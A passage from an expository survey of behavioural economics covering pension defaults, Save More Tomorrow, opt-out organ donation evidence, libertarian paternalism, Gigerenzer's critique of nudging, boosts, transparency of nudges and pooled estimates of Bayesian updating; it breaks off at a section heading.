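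Many of the new members kept both the 3% rate and the low-risk fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default also reduced the number of people who saved more than 3%. Employers often add 50 cents for each dollar an employee saves, up to 6% of pay. With such an employer, a person earning $40,000 receives $1,200 a year by saving 6%, but only $600 by saving 3%. So automatic enrolment can cost people money if they would otherwise have signed up at the higher rate.

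### Present bias and Save More Tomorrow

Many people who want to save more keep putting it off. Economists often attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything later. Suppose an employee counts all later costs and benefits at half their value. Saving $100 this month means spending $100 less now, and she expects it to add $150 to her pension. The pension counts for only $75 today, so she spends the money. If she considers saving $100 a year from now, she halves both sums, and $75 of pension outweighs $50 of spending, so she plans to start next year. When next year comes, the spending counts for $100 again and she changes her mind. A person who discounted the future at a steady yearly rate would not reverse the decision in this way.

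Present bias also makes small obstacles matter. If filling in the pension form feels like a $60 chore and each week of delay loses an employee $10 in employer contributions, doing it tonight feels like $60. If she gives future costs half weight, doing it next week feels like half of $70, or $35. She faces the same comparison every week, and after a year she has lost $520 to avoid a $60 chore.

Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler designed the Save More Tomorrow plan around these habits. Employees agree in advance to save part of each future pay rise, so their saving rate goes up with every rise until it reaches a set limit or they opt out. Because the commitment concerns future pay, present bias does not discourage it. In *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, Benartzi and Thaler (2013) add that employees never see their pay fall, which avoids loss aversion, and that inertia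 then keeps them in the plan.

At the first company to use the Save More Tomorrow plan, a financial adviser met employees individually and told most of them to save more at once. The adviser offered the plan to those who refused, and 78% of them joined. The average saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months, and most of them were still in the plan after four pay rises (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004). The employees who had taken the adviser's first recommendation went from 4.4% to about 9% and stayed there. Employees were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those who joined the plan may have been readier to save than those who refused both offers. But they had just turned down a larger immediate increase, so they probably would not have nearly quadrupled their saving rate without the plan.

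The plan works partly because people look at the dollar amount on their payslip rather than what it will buy, so employees may also give up more than they notice. Someone who earns $40,000 and saves 3.5% keeps $38,600 before tax. After getting a 4% rise and raising her saving rate to 6.5%, she keeps $38,896. If prices have gone up by 3%, that buys less than $38,600 did before.

### Organ donors by default

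Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein applied the same idea to organ donation in 2003. Their paper *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004) describes an online experiment in which 161 people imagined they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they said so, and 42% of them chose to be donors. Others read that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% of them remained donors. When people had to choose without any default, 79% agreed to donate.

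Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, 4% to 28% of the population had agreed to donate, while in the seven where people had to opt out, 86% to nearly 100% counted as donors. The chart of this comparison became one of the best known in behavioural science, and many writers misread it. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing it as showing how many people are willing to donate. For the opt-out countries, it shows only how many people had not objected, including everyone who had never heard of the register.

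Johnson and Goldstein also examined actual donations. After adjusting for differences such as religion and transplant facilities, they estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries, a gap of 16%. Such adjustments can miss many other differences between countries, so later researchers studied what happened when a country changed its law.

Their results conflict. Schulze Spuentrup (2023) compared Argentina and Wales with countries that had kept opt-in, and found that donation rose markedly after the change and stayed higher. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed the same two countries along with Chile, Sweden and Uruguay. After allowing for the yearly growth in donation already under way, they found no increase. Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out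 effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six places that switched with 18 countries that did not, and estimated a gain of 1.2 deceased donors per million, or 7%. Their margin of error runs from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 3.1, which includes both no effect and the gap of 2.3 that Johnson and Goldstein had estimated.

The same researchers found a drawback that nobody had expected in 2003. After the switch, the number of living donors, most of whom give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29%. In their surveys and experiments, people under an opt-out rule were more likely to think there were already enough organs and less willing to donate to friends or strangers. A deceased donor provides 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average, so 1.2 extra deceased donors would supply about two kidneys, less than half the number lost from living donors. Three of the six places changed their law in 2020 or 2021,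 when the pandemic disrupted transplants everywhere, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

Families explain much of the gap between registration and donation, because relatives in all six places could still refuse when the law changed. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite American records in which hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often when the patient had registered as a donor. Some of that difference arises because people who register tend to have willing relatives. But relatives can also learn from a registration what the patient wanted, which is hard to infer when someone simply hasn't opted out.

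In England, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation of opt out legislation in England* (2023) put the consent rate at 61% after the 2020 law, against an expected 78%. The law came into force during the first lockdown, so its effect is hard to isolate. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, take a more favourable view of presumed consent, but they call it one factor among many and recommend investment in the hospital services that recover organs. Changing a default reliably changes donor registrations, but its effect on donation in hospitals is much less certain.

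### Why people stay with the default

Johnson and Goldstein proposed three reasons why defaults work. Opting out takes effort, which present bias magnifies. People may also take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, they may treat the default as what they already have, so changing it feels like a loss.

Loss aversion can keep people at either default. Suppose being a donor gives a woman satisfaction worth 10 and discomfort worth 8 at the thought of surgeons opening her body. If losses count double and she is a non-donor by default, she compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 16 and doesn't sign up. If she is a donor by default, she compares a gain of 8 from leaving with a loss of 20 and stays. Without loss aversion, she would donate under either default.

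Effort cannot explain the default's effect in the online experiment, where changing it took one click. It probably does explain why the gap between countries was larger, since people there had to fill in forms, make telephone calls or post letters. Car insurance shows a similar pattern. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both offered drivers a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue for pain and suffering. New Jersey made the limited policy the default and 79% of drivers kept it, while Pennsylvania made the full right to sue the default and 70% kept that. The share of drivers with the full right therefore differed by 49 percentage points, compared with 30 points in a questionnaire that used the same two defaults but made switching almost effortless.

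Madrian and Shea attributed the behaviour of pension savers to inertia and to the belief that the company's default was investment advice. An employee who thinks the company studied the question has a sensible reason to follow its default, as long as the company did study it. But if the effort of switching is the cause, many people may be stuck with a default they don't want, and an easier form would help them. The role of loss aversion is the least certain, because estimates of it vary so much for small losses.

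### Libertarian paternalism

Thaler and Sunstein turned these findings into a general argument. They imagined the director of a company cafeteria who learns that customers take more of whatever food comes first. She could arrange the food to make the customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. As Thaler (2008) put it in *Libertarian Paternalism*, "It's impossible not to meddle." Thaler and Sunstein thought nobody would defend the last two policies. They called their position libertarian paternalism because the institution steers people towards what is good for them but leaves them free to choose something else.

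In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), Sunstein and Thaler write that "a form of paternalism cannot be avoided", but their argument proves less than that. By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if someone selects it to make the people it influences better off. A cafeteria director who puts the cheapest dishes first for some other reason influences her customers without being a paternalist. Influence is unavoidable when there has to be a default or an order of dishes, but planners can still choose their motive. Reminders and warnings can be left out altogether.

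They also had to say who decides what "better off" means. In 2003 they wanted to measure it "as objectively as possible", and described bad choices as those that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental abilities and perfect willpower. In their 2008 book, *Nudge*, they aimed instead to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This protects better against officials who impose their own tastes, but it leaves open when the person should judge, since a diner may want cake at the counter and regret it an hour later.

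Sometimes people can easily be asked which option they prefer. In a study by Benartzi and Thaler, employees compared the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios, one of which was their own. Only 20% preferred their own to the median portfolio of their fellow employees. Where people can't be asked directly, Thaler and Sunstein suggested setting the default to what most people would choose if they had to decide, requiring everyone to decide, or using the default that the fewest people opt out of.

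Both rules favour the donor default in Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment. Most people chose to donate when they had to decide, and fewer people left the donor default (18%) than left the non-donor default (42%). The rule of picking the default that the fewest people leave works badly when opting out is a nuisance, because few people will then leave any default, and staying is weak evidence of what they want.

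### What counts as a nudge

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Several common policies are borderline cases.

A small fee, such as the five pence that large shops in England had to charge for a plastic bag from 2015, forbids nothing and is tiny compared with the cost of a week's shopping. Whether it counts as a nudge depends on how one reads "significantly" in the definition. *Nudging and Its Discontents* (Sunstein, 2026) uses a slightly different test, which excludes "material incentives". It is clearer to call the charge a price, even if it works mostly by reminding shoppers to bring a bag.

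A warning label on cigarettes is a nudge for smokers, who can ignore it, but a legal requirement for the manufacturers that must print it. The definition also doesn't require smokers to be irrational. Someone who learns a new fact from the label, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts on them has still responded to a nudge.

An opt-out that is hard to find fails the test, even if it is free and guaranteed by law. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a mild case, in which the cafeteria director moves the desserts to a separate place so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. They accept this as long as the desserts are not hard to find, because some diners would welcome help in resisting temptation. Putting a cancellation page behind six menus does not help people in this way. By this standard, some of the donor registers in the 2003 comparison were poor examples of a nudge, because people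 could leave them only by telephone or post. These obstacles probably also made the defaults look more powerful.

### The main types and the limits they work on

Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment. A finer division goes by the human limit that each nudge addresses:

| Type | Example | Human limit | Who should be unaffected |
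|---|---|---|---|
| Default | automatic pension enrolment | inertia | people who have already decided and find switching easy |
| Reminder | text message before a doctor's appointment | limited attention | people who remember but do not want to go |
| Disclosure | side-effect warning on a medicine | misjudged risk | people who already know the risk |
| Simplification | shorter form for student aid | present bias and limited attention | people who would have finished the long form |
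| Social comparison | letter about neighbours' energy use | the wish to conform | people who don't care what others do |

The last column can be used to check the diagnosis. For example, if text messages do not reduce missed appointments, patients were probably not forgetting them, and the clinic should look for another cause, such as its opening hours.

How well disclosure works depends on how the information is presented as well as what it contains, as with natural frequencies. In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll showed that Americans misjudge fuel savings when fuel economy is given in miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 10-mpg car with a 20-mpg one saves 500 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 mpg saves only 200, although the second improvement looks larger. Official labels on new American cars now also state gallons per 100 miles.

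Making a process simpler can help people when information alone does not. Eric Bettinger and colleagues arranged for tax preparers to help low-income American families complete the application for student aid, which took about ten minutes because the tax return already held most of the answers. Among final-year high-school students whose families received this help, 36% went on to complete two years of college, compared with 28% of those whose families did not. Only telling families how much aid they could get did not make them more likely to apply.

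Social comparison may also work by giving people evidence about what is normal or sensible, apart from any pressure to conform. In a series of American trials that Hunt Allcott analysed in 2011, letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' reduced consumption by about 2% on average.

### The Behavioural Insights Team

Governments began using these ideas before they had special units for them. In 2006 the United States changed its pension law to encourage automatic enrolment, and a 2008 British law required employers to enrol their workers from 2012. In 2010 David Cameron's new British government set up the Behavioural Insights Team in the Cabinet Office, under the psychologist David Halpern and with Thaler as an adviser. It was the first government unit devoted to nudging, and the press soon called it the Nudge Unit. The government planned to close it after two years unless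 it saved at least ten times what it cost.

The team became known for running randomised trials of small changes. In one, the tax authority sent different letters to people who had not paid on time. The most effective letter said that nine out of ten people in the UK paid on time and that the recipient was in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within about three weeks by roughly five percentage points over the standard letter, at almost no extra cost.

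Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012. He writes that it issued more than 2,000 regulations and that the vast majority did not involve nudges. In 2014 the United States set up its own behavioural team, and the British government turned its unit into a company that it owned jointly with the unit's employees and the charity Nesta. By 2018 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted about 200 public bodies worldwide that applied behavioural science to policy, and the World Bank and the United Nations had their own teams.

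## 2008–2019: Do nudges depend on people being irrational?

In many countries, women over 50 receive a letter inviting them to breast cancer screening at a set time and place. The letter often adds that early detection reduces deaths from breast cancer by 20%. In his 2015 critique of libertarian paternalism, Gigerenzer treats this letter as two nudges. The preset appointment exploits inertia, because some women who would never have booked one will not bother to cancel it. The 20% figure exploits the fact that most readers don't ask what it is a percentage of. Over ten years, about 5 in every 1,000 women die of breast cancer without screening, and about 4 in 1,000 die with it. The 20% reduction therefore means about one fewer breast cancer death per 1,000 women.

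Few people know the second figure. In a survey of nine European countries, more than 90% of respondents either did not know the benefit of breast and prostate screening or overestimated it at least tenfold. Women in the EU knew less about the benefit than Russian women, whom nobody had tried to persuade with relative figures.

Gigerenzer thinks trials with more than 500,000 women give no evidence that the benefits of screening exceed its harms. A British panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot was more favourable in 2012. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women to screening for 20 years from the age of 50 prevents about 43 deaths from breast cancer, while doctors find about 129 cancers that would never have caused trouble. A woman could reasonably accept or decline screening on those figures, but she can't weigh them if she is only told "20%".

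### Gigerenzer's case

Gigerenzer objects to one justification for nudges, not to nudges as such. He finds in Thaler and Sunstein's work the argument that people reason badly in systematic ways and that education can do little about it. The second claim is necessary because otherwise a government could just teach its citizens to avoid these mistakes. He has some grounds for this reading. In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein listed failures to follow Bayes' rule among the findings that motivated their proposal, and Thaler later told the journal Nature that "our ability to de-bias people is quite limited". Other writers compare errors of judgement to visual illusions, which persist even after a person has measured the lines. Gigerenzer complains that this comparison makes teaching look hopeless without testing whether it works.

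He argues against the first claim using his points about base rates, heuristics and informative wording, and adds a well-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman. In it, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When other people see the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will die under the first, most prefer the gamble.

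Gigerenzer points out that the description of the certain programme, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400. If some readers take it to mean at least 200, the certain programme really is better than the gamble, and if they take "400 will die" to mean at least 400, it is worse. Several researchers found that the framing effect disappeared when they stated both numbers. A review of 40 studies of medical wording found that patients were more willing to have surgery when they heard survival rates rather than death rates, but found no such effect for drugs or vaccines, or when the decisions were real.

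The evidence on teaching is more important for his conclusion. Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the relevant probabilities and asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Only 21% got the answer right, but 87% did after one session on turning probabilities into natural frequencies. In Beijing, Liqi Zhu and Gigerenzer gave 135 children problems of this kind. With natural frequencies, most of the sixth-graders, a third of the fifth-graders and a sixth of the fourth-graders could solve them exactly, but no child could solve any of them with percentages.

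These results refute the claim that people can't learn to reason with statistics, but they do not show that such lessons change what people do. The doctors and children solved problems that a teacher had set them in a familiar form. Gigerenzer also cites the lower rate of obesity among educated people, but they differ from others in income and much else. Many of the mistakes that interest governments do not come from ignorance, since an employee who has put off her pension form for a year may know that she should fill it in.

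His last argument is that the people who design nudges have the same biases as everyone else, and that many have motives other than helping people. In American studies, 70% to 80% of primary care doctors misunderstood survival statistics for cancer screening, and 93% of 824 doctors in Pennsylvania admitted practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. Well-meaning people also nudge others towards useless things. Some health campaigners urged women to examine their breasts every month by stressing what they might lose if they didn't and telling them that most women did. Randomised trials found that self-examination led to more biopsies but did not reduce deaths.

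### The reply

Dhami, al-Nowaihi and Sunstein argue in *Heuristics and Public Policy* that the case for nudges does not require people to be irrational. One of their examples, which Sunstein was still citing in 2026, is GPS navigation. A driver in a strange city may update her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule and still get lost, and the GPS helps her without forcing her to take any road. The example shows that some nudges help rational people. But the driver chooses her own destination, whereas the clinic that sends the screening letter has already chosen the recipient's goal.

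They also reply that many nudges simply inform people, which is what Gigerenzer wants. By the usual definition, a doctor who says "4 in 1,000 instead of 5" is nudging, because she changes how she presents a choice but leaves the patient free to make it. Gigerenzer agrees that his own methods count as nudges in this broad sense. This part of the dispute is largely about words, and practitioners seem to have treated it that way. The Behavioural Insights Team rejected the charge that it thinks people are "dumb", and reported that it had used Gigerenzer's research in its work on decisions in children's social work.

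The strongest point in defence of nudges is that most of them address inattention or weak self-control. A text message reminding someone of a doctor's appointment can be justified without evidence of errors in probability judgment, such as the Linda problem. Gigerenzer's article examines framing, base rates and heuristics, and gives little attention to people who fail to do what they already intend. Forgetting and procrastinating are still departures from Bayesian rationality, so these nudges do depend on people having limits, but not on people reasoning badly about probability or being unable to learn to do better.

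Finally, Dhami and his co-authors argue that if officials are ignorant or self-interested, this is a stronger objection to bans and mandates, which people cannot refuse, than to nudges. Uruguay, for example, made screening compulsory every two years for working women aged 40 to 59, while a European woman who distrusts her screening letter can throw it away. The comparison is fair, but Gigerenzer proposes education, not compulsion, as the alternative to nudges. An advantage of bans is that parliaments debate them and newspapers attack them, whereas a poorly chosen default may go unnoticed for years.

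### What each kind of nudge assumes

The two sides misunderstand each other partly because they have different nudges in mind. It helps to ask whether a nudge would affect a Bayesian agent, someone who is fully rational by Bayesian standards, and, separately, what would justify using it.

| Nudge | Would it affect a Bayesian agent? | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that contains a new fact | yes, she would update her beliefs | the fact is true and matters to her |
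| Reminder | only if she can forget | she wants to do the thing |
| Shorter form | yes, if the long one was not worth the effort | it saves people effort |
| Default that is easy to refuse | hardly, unless she takes it as advice | it suits most of the people who keep it |
| "20%" without the starting risk | no, if she knows the starting risk | hard to find, since it works by misleading people |

Defaults are the difficult case, as an invented example shows. Suppose joining the pension plan is worth somewhere between −$500 and +$500 to each employee, with every value equally common, and employees would pay $10 to avoid returning a form. If they have to sign up, those who value the plan at more than $10 will join, which is 49% of them. If the company enrols them automatically, those who value it at more than −$10 will stay, which is 51%. A default that is easy to refuse therefore changes the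 behaviour of only the people who hardly care either way, who are 2% of employees in this example.

For effort alone to produce the rise from 49% to 86% that Madrian and Shea found, employees would have to dislike filling in the form as much as losing about $185. Present bias could make them dislike it that much, but the rise could also occur without any bias. If employees took automatic enrolment as a sign that the plan was worth $350 more than they had thought, everyone who had valued it above −$360 would stay enrolled, and that is exactly 86% of employees. So the size of a default's effect does not show whether people are being lazy or reasonable.

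Neither explanation shows that enrolment is good for the people enrolled, which requires evidence about what they need or want. A default can be justified even if everyone is perfectly rational. Suppose 800 of 1,000 employees want to join, and the nuisance of signing up or opting out is equivalent to $10 per person. Requiring people to sign up costs the 800 a total of $8,000, while enrolling everyone automatically costs the other 200 a total of $2,000.

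### Accepting the default as a sensible rule

Gigerenzer's approach suggests that people may follow defaults for good reasons. In 2006 Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein asked people to imagine that they were policymakers choosing a default for organ donation. Those who were willing to be donors and thought others should be too were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants saw only which default the policymakers had chosen, and inferred from it what the policymakers believed. A preregistered repeat of the study with 602 Americans was titled after its main finding, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*.

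In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue that defaults work partly as advice, and that people's responses depend on whether they trust the person who set the default. Pooled experiments by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues are consistent with this. According to Columbia Business School, defaults worked better when researchers had designed them to look like an endorsement or like something people already had, and some defaults had no effect.

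Accepting the default is then a heuristic that ignores almost everything about the options, and its success depends on who chose the default. Suppose an employee has to pick one of two pension funds and would find the better one 60% of the time by herself. An informed and well-meaning employer makes the better fund the default 90% of the time. An employer who earns a commission on one of the funds does so only 30% of the time. If she thinks the employer is well-meaning with probability *h*, the default is right with probability

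0.9*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*),

which is more than 0.6 when *h* is above one half. She should accept the default if she thinks the employer is more likely to be honest than not. If she thinks otherwise, she should choose for herself, or even take the other fund.

People seem to consider the motives of whoever set the default. In *Communicating through Defaults*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) ran laboratory experiments in which one person set a default for another. When the two had similar interests, the defaults contained more information and people were more likely to accept them. But in a second experiment, people followed defaults more often than they took equally informative advice. Information therefore explains only part of the effect, and the rest may come from something else, such as inertia.

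People can also keep trusting defaults that are no longer reliable. De Haan and Linde (2018), in *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’*, gave one group of participants good defaults and another group random ones. The first group chose the default almost every time, according to *Default options can lead to poorer choices*, an article from the researchers' own institution, the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). After 25 rounds the experimenters made all the defaults random. People who were used to good defaults kept following the defaults more than the others did, and made worse choices as a result.

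Their trust was reasonable at first, since 25 good defaults are strong evidence of a good source. It becomes dangerous when the source changes without notice, for example when a new pension provider takes over an employer's plan. An official who sets good defaults may therefore make people easier targets for a company that sets bad ones. Sunstein accepts that private companies also nudge, sometimes harming their customers, and says the worst examples amount to manipulation.

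### Boosts

Gigerenzer's alternative to libertarian paternalism is to teach people to handle risk. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) developed this idea into a general class of policies they call boosts. A boost is meant to improve a person's ability to decide, while a nudge is meant to change a particular decision. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) trace the difference to whether Simon's bounded rationality is understood as a list of biases or as the use of simple rules that suit their surroundings. The table gives their main comparisons, leaving out nudges that only inform.

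| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | behaviour | skills and knowledge |
| How it treats human limits | works with them | tries to reduce them or get round them |
| When it ends | people probably return to their old behaviour | the effect should last |
| How far it reaches | one setting | any setting where the skill applies |
| Whether people must cooperate | often not | yes, and they can decline |

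The nudge Save More Tomorrow uses employees' present bias and inertia to raise their retirement savings. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch a boost with the same aim, which would teach a few simple rules, such as dividing money equally among sensible funds, and help people imagine themselves in old age. In experiments by Hal Hershfield and colleagues, people who had interacted with digitally aged images of themselves were more willing to choose later payments over immediate ones.

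Some boosts are a single rule. Herzog and Hertwig, in *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken*, suggest asking for the absolute risks whenever somebody gives a relative one, which would help the readers of the screening letter. In their example, a 100% increase in risk means that 2 women in 7,000 are affected instead of 1. The rule also works on advertisements and newspaper articles, which no health ministry controls. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff regard this reach as the main advantage of boosts over warnings and labels.

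The best evidence for lasting effects comes from teaching statistical reasoning. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer used a computer program to teach people, in less than two hours, to turn probabilities into natural frequencies. Fifteen weeks later, the participants performed as well as they had right after the training.

Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar compared two courses for owners of very small businesses. One taught standard accounting, and the other taught rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers and moving cash between them only with a written IOU. The rules-of-thumb course did more to improve the owners' financial practices and the quality of their records.

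In 2014 Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer pooled 201 studies of financial literacy and education. They estimated that financial education explained only 0.1% of the differences in people's financial behaviour, and found that its effects faded with time. In 2022 Tim Kaiser and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 people. Financial education improved behaviour by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This effect is much smaller than the jump in participation when a company enrols people automatically.

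Most financial courses are also poor examples of boosts, since they teach facts about interest and inflation rather than simple rules. Evidence that boosts change behaviour for years is therefore still thin, although lasting change is supposed to distinguish them from nudges. In *Moving from nudging to boosting*, Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) nevertheless call for a general shift towards boosts, citing the Covid-19 pandemic as a reminder of how much societies struggle with global problems. Like nudges, boosts depend on a claim about the mind. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Boosting decision-making skills* bases them on the premise that people can decide much better than experts often assume. This premise is well supported for understanding risks but much less so for saving money or losing weight.

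The two approaches can be combined. Sunstein has written that some of the best nudges are boosts, and a company can enrol its employees automatically while teaching them how to choose a fund. But an official who wants people to act against their own wishes has a reason to avoid boosts, because people who understand the screening figures are harder to steer by quoting "20%". Gigerenzer expects that well-informed women would be less likely to attend screening.

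### Whether people have true preferences

The economist Robert Sugden raised an objection that would hold even if Kahneman and Tversky were entirely right. In a 2016 paper, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that Thaler and Sunstein's original standard, what people would choose if they had no mental limits, assumes there is a rational person inside each real one, whose preferences would emerge without the errors.

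A diner might take cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. Even if she learned every fact about both dishes and reasoned without a mistake, she might still prefer whichever one she saw first, because facts and logic can't determine how much she should care about taste and how much about health. If so, she has no true preference between the dishes for the cafeteria director to serve.

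The same difficulty affects present bias. An employee who intends to start saving next year, but spends the money when the year comes, has two conflicting views. A planner who calls the first her real preference and the second a lapse is choosing between them. The planner may be right, but the psychological evidence shows only that the two views conflict.

This objection points to a tension in libertarian paternalism. Its advocates must assume that people's choices depend on trivial details, since otherwise nudges would not work or be needed. They must also assume that people have stable underlying preferences, since otherwise people's own judgement could not guide the nudge. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposed giving up the search for such preferences. He wants institutions to give people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are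 inconsistent.

Sunstein answered in 2018 by distinguishing between cases. Some people, like a driver using a GPS, know what they want before anyone nudges them. Others, like a smoker who wants to quit, acknowledge a self-control problem. But he conceded that some people would be content with whichever option the planner made the default, so their own judgement does not determine which nudge is best. Sugden also objected to the self-control case, arguing that people who say they ought to eat less cake are not necessarily asking the cafeteria to make them do it.

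The clearest reply to Sugden is to let people decide whether they want the help. Employees chose to join Save More Tomorrow, so nobody had to guess at their true preferences. Staying in a plan after automatic enrolment is weaker evidence of what people want. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, a review of 61 studies, suggests requiring people to make an active choice, which can reduce both the loss of autonomy and the harm from unsuitable defaults. However, this takes everyone's time, and the order of the dishes will still influence a diner with no settled preference. A planner who cannot avoid influencing her can't claim merely to be carrying out her wishes, and has to openly defend some other standard, such as her health or the cost of the food.

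### Do nudges work only in the dark?

Critics also call nudges manipulative. Sunstein has defined manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. By this definition, a default that relies on inattention may be manipulative, while a truthful warning is not. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that such techniques "work best in the dark". If he is right, a government that tells people about these nudges makes them less effective.

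Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Each compared people who received a nudge with people who received the same nudge and a message disclosing it. Disclosure made the nudges slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations. If half of the people with a covert nudge chose the intended option, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 55%. Disclosure made no clear difference to how people felt about the nudge or the people behind it.

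Even the small gain may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias reduced it to slightly below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. When Bruns and colleagues looked only at experiments that also included a group without any nudge, transparent and covert nudges worked equally well. In some studies, the disclosure also asked participants to help the researchers, which could have increased compliance by itself. The evidence gives little support to Bovens's fear, but it is narrow. About 88% of the comparisons tested defaults, and disclosure had almost no effect in the only two that took place outside a laboratory or an online survey.

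In *Is a transparent nudge a better one?* (Behavioural Public Policy Blog, 2026), Robin Cuypers describes an experiment with a different kind of nudge. The 1,916 participants each chose a dish from an imaginary restaurant menu. Most versions of the menu put the sustainable dishes in a separate frame labelled "chef's choice", with a sustainability score. This design made people more likely to choose those dishes, but also made them feel slightly less free. Some participants read a message saying that the menu used behavioural techniques, and others read about its purpose, how it worked, or all of this together. None of the messages changed what people ordered or restored their sense of freedom.

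These results suggest that governments can disclose their nudges without losing much of the effect. They are less reassuring about autonomy, because people may have understood the message and been happy to go along with the nudge, or they may have skipped the message. Disclosing a technique also does not correct misleading information. A clinic could tell women that it booked their appointments in advance to raise attendance, and they would still not know that the 20% reduction means 4 deaths in 1,000 instead of 5.

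## 2018–2026: The updating evidence pooled, and explanations from noise and limited computation

Both sides of the dispute over nudges relied on particular experiments, and it is easy to choose experiments that make people look either good or bad at judging probabilities. For his 2018 survey, Benjamin tried to find all the evidence for and against each supposed bias and pooled the experiments that used comparable problems. He concluded that people update too little in some situations and too much in others, and that researchers should work out which situations produce which error.

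### The updating regression

Benjamin compared the experiments with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It is the formula with exponents *c* and *d* again, after taking logarithms:

log posterior odds = *c* × log likelihood ratio + *d* × log prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so researchers can use ordinary regression on many answers to estimate *c*, the weight on the evidence, and *d*, the weight on the prior odds. A Bayesian has *c* = *d* = 1. A *c* below 1 means that a person underweights the evidence, and a *d* below 1 is base-rate neglect.

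In the cab problem, the usual answer of 0.80 corresponds to *c* = 1 and *d* = 0, which ignores the prior odds and uses only the witness's likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Someone with *c* = *d* = 0.5 takes the square root of the correct odds of 12 to 17. This gives odds of 0.84 to 1, or a probability of about 0.46, close to the right answer of 0.41.

Researchers can't infer both *c* and *d* from a single answer. A person with *c* = 2 and *d* = 0.8 would also say 0.80, because she gives the witness's evidence too much weight and the base rate slightly too little. To separate the two, researchers vary the evidence and the base rate independently. They can also make the prior odds even, as Edwards did with his two bags of chips, so any error must come from *c*.

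### The pooled estimates

| Type of experiment | Weight on evidence (*c*) | Weight on prior odds (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample shown at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The same, with payment for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| A single chip or card | 0.70 | – |
| Evidence shown one piece at a time | 0.53 | 0.88 |

With *c* = 0.20, evidence that should move even odds to 100 to 1 moves them only to about 5 to 2. This *c* is so low partly because people ignore sample size, and so miss most of the information in a large sample. They do much better with one chip. Someone with *c* = 0.70 who draws a red chip from one of Edwards's bags puts the probability that it is the mostly red bag at 0.64, where the right answer is 0.70.

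People used the evidence better, but the prior odds worse, in experiments that paid them. Payment may not be the cause, since the comparison is between different experiments, but the results give little support to the idea that people would follow Bayes' rule if they tried harder.

The estimate of *d* is highest when people see the evidence piece by piece, but there it measures something different, because the prior odds at each step are the person's own previous answer. It shows how well she retains what she has already learned, and small losses compound. With *d* = 0.88, a chip drawn ten draws ago keeps only 28% of its original influence. Even if she drew only red chips forever, her confidence in the mostly red bag would never rise above 98%.

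C. Michael Troutman and James Shanteau had found an example of this leak in 1977. After seeing two beads that made one of two boxes more likely, people gave that box an average probability of 69.9%. The experimenter then "drew" a sample of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. Apparently, just being asked to update weakened people's existing beliefs.

People also differ widely around these averages. In several of the experiments, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer when they received new evidence. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, tested many updating biases in one experiment and found that individuals differ a great deal, while most of the biases cancel out across the group. A formula that fits the average may therefore describe very few people.

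### Which biases the evidence supports

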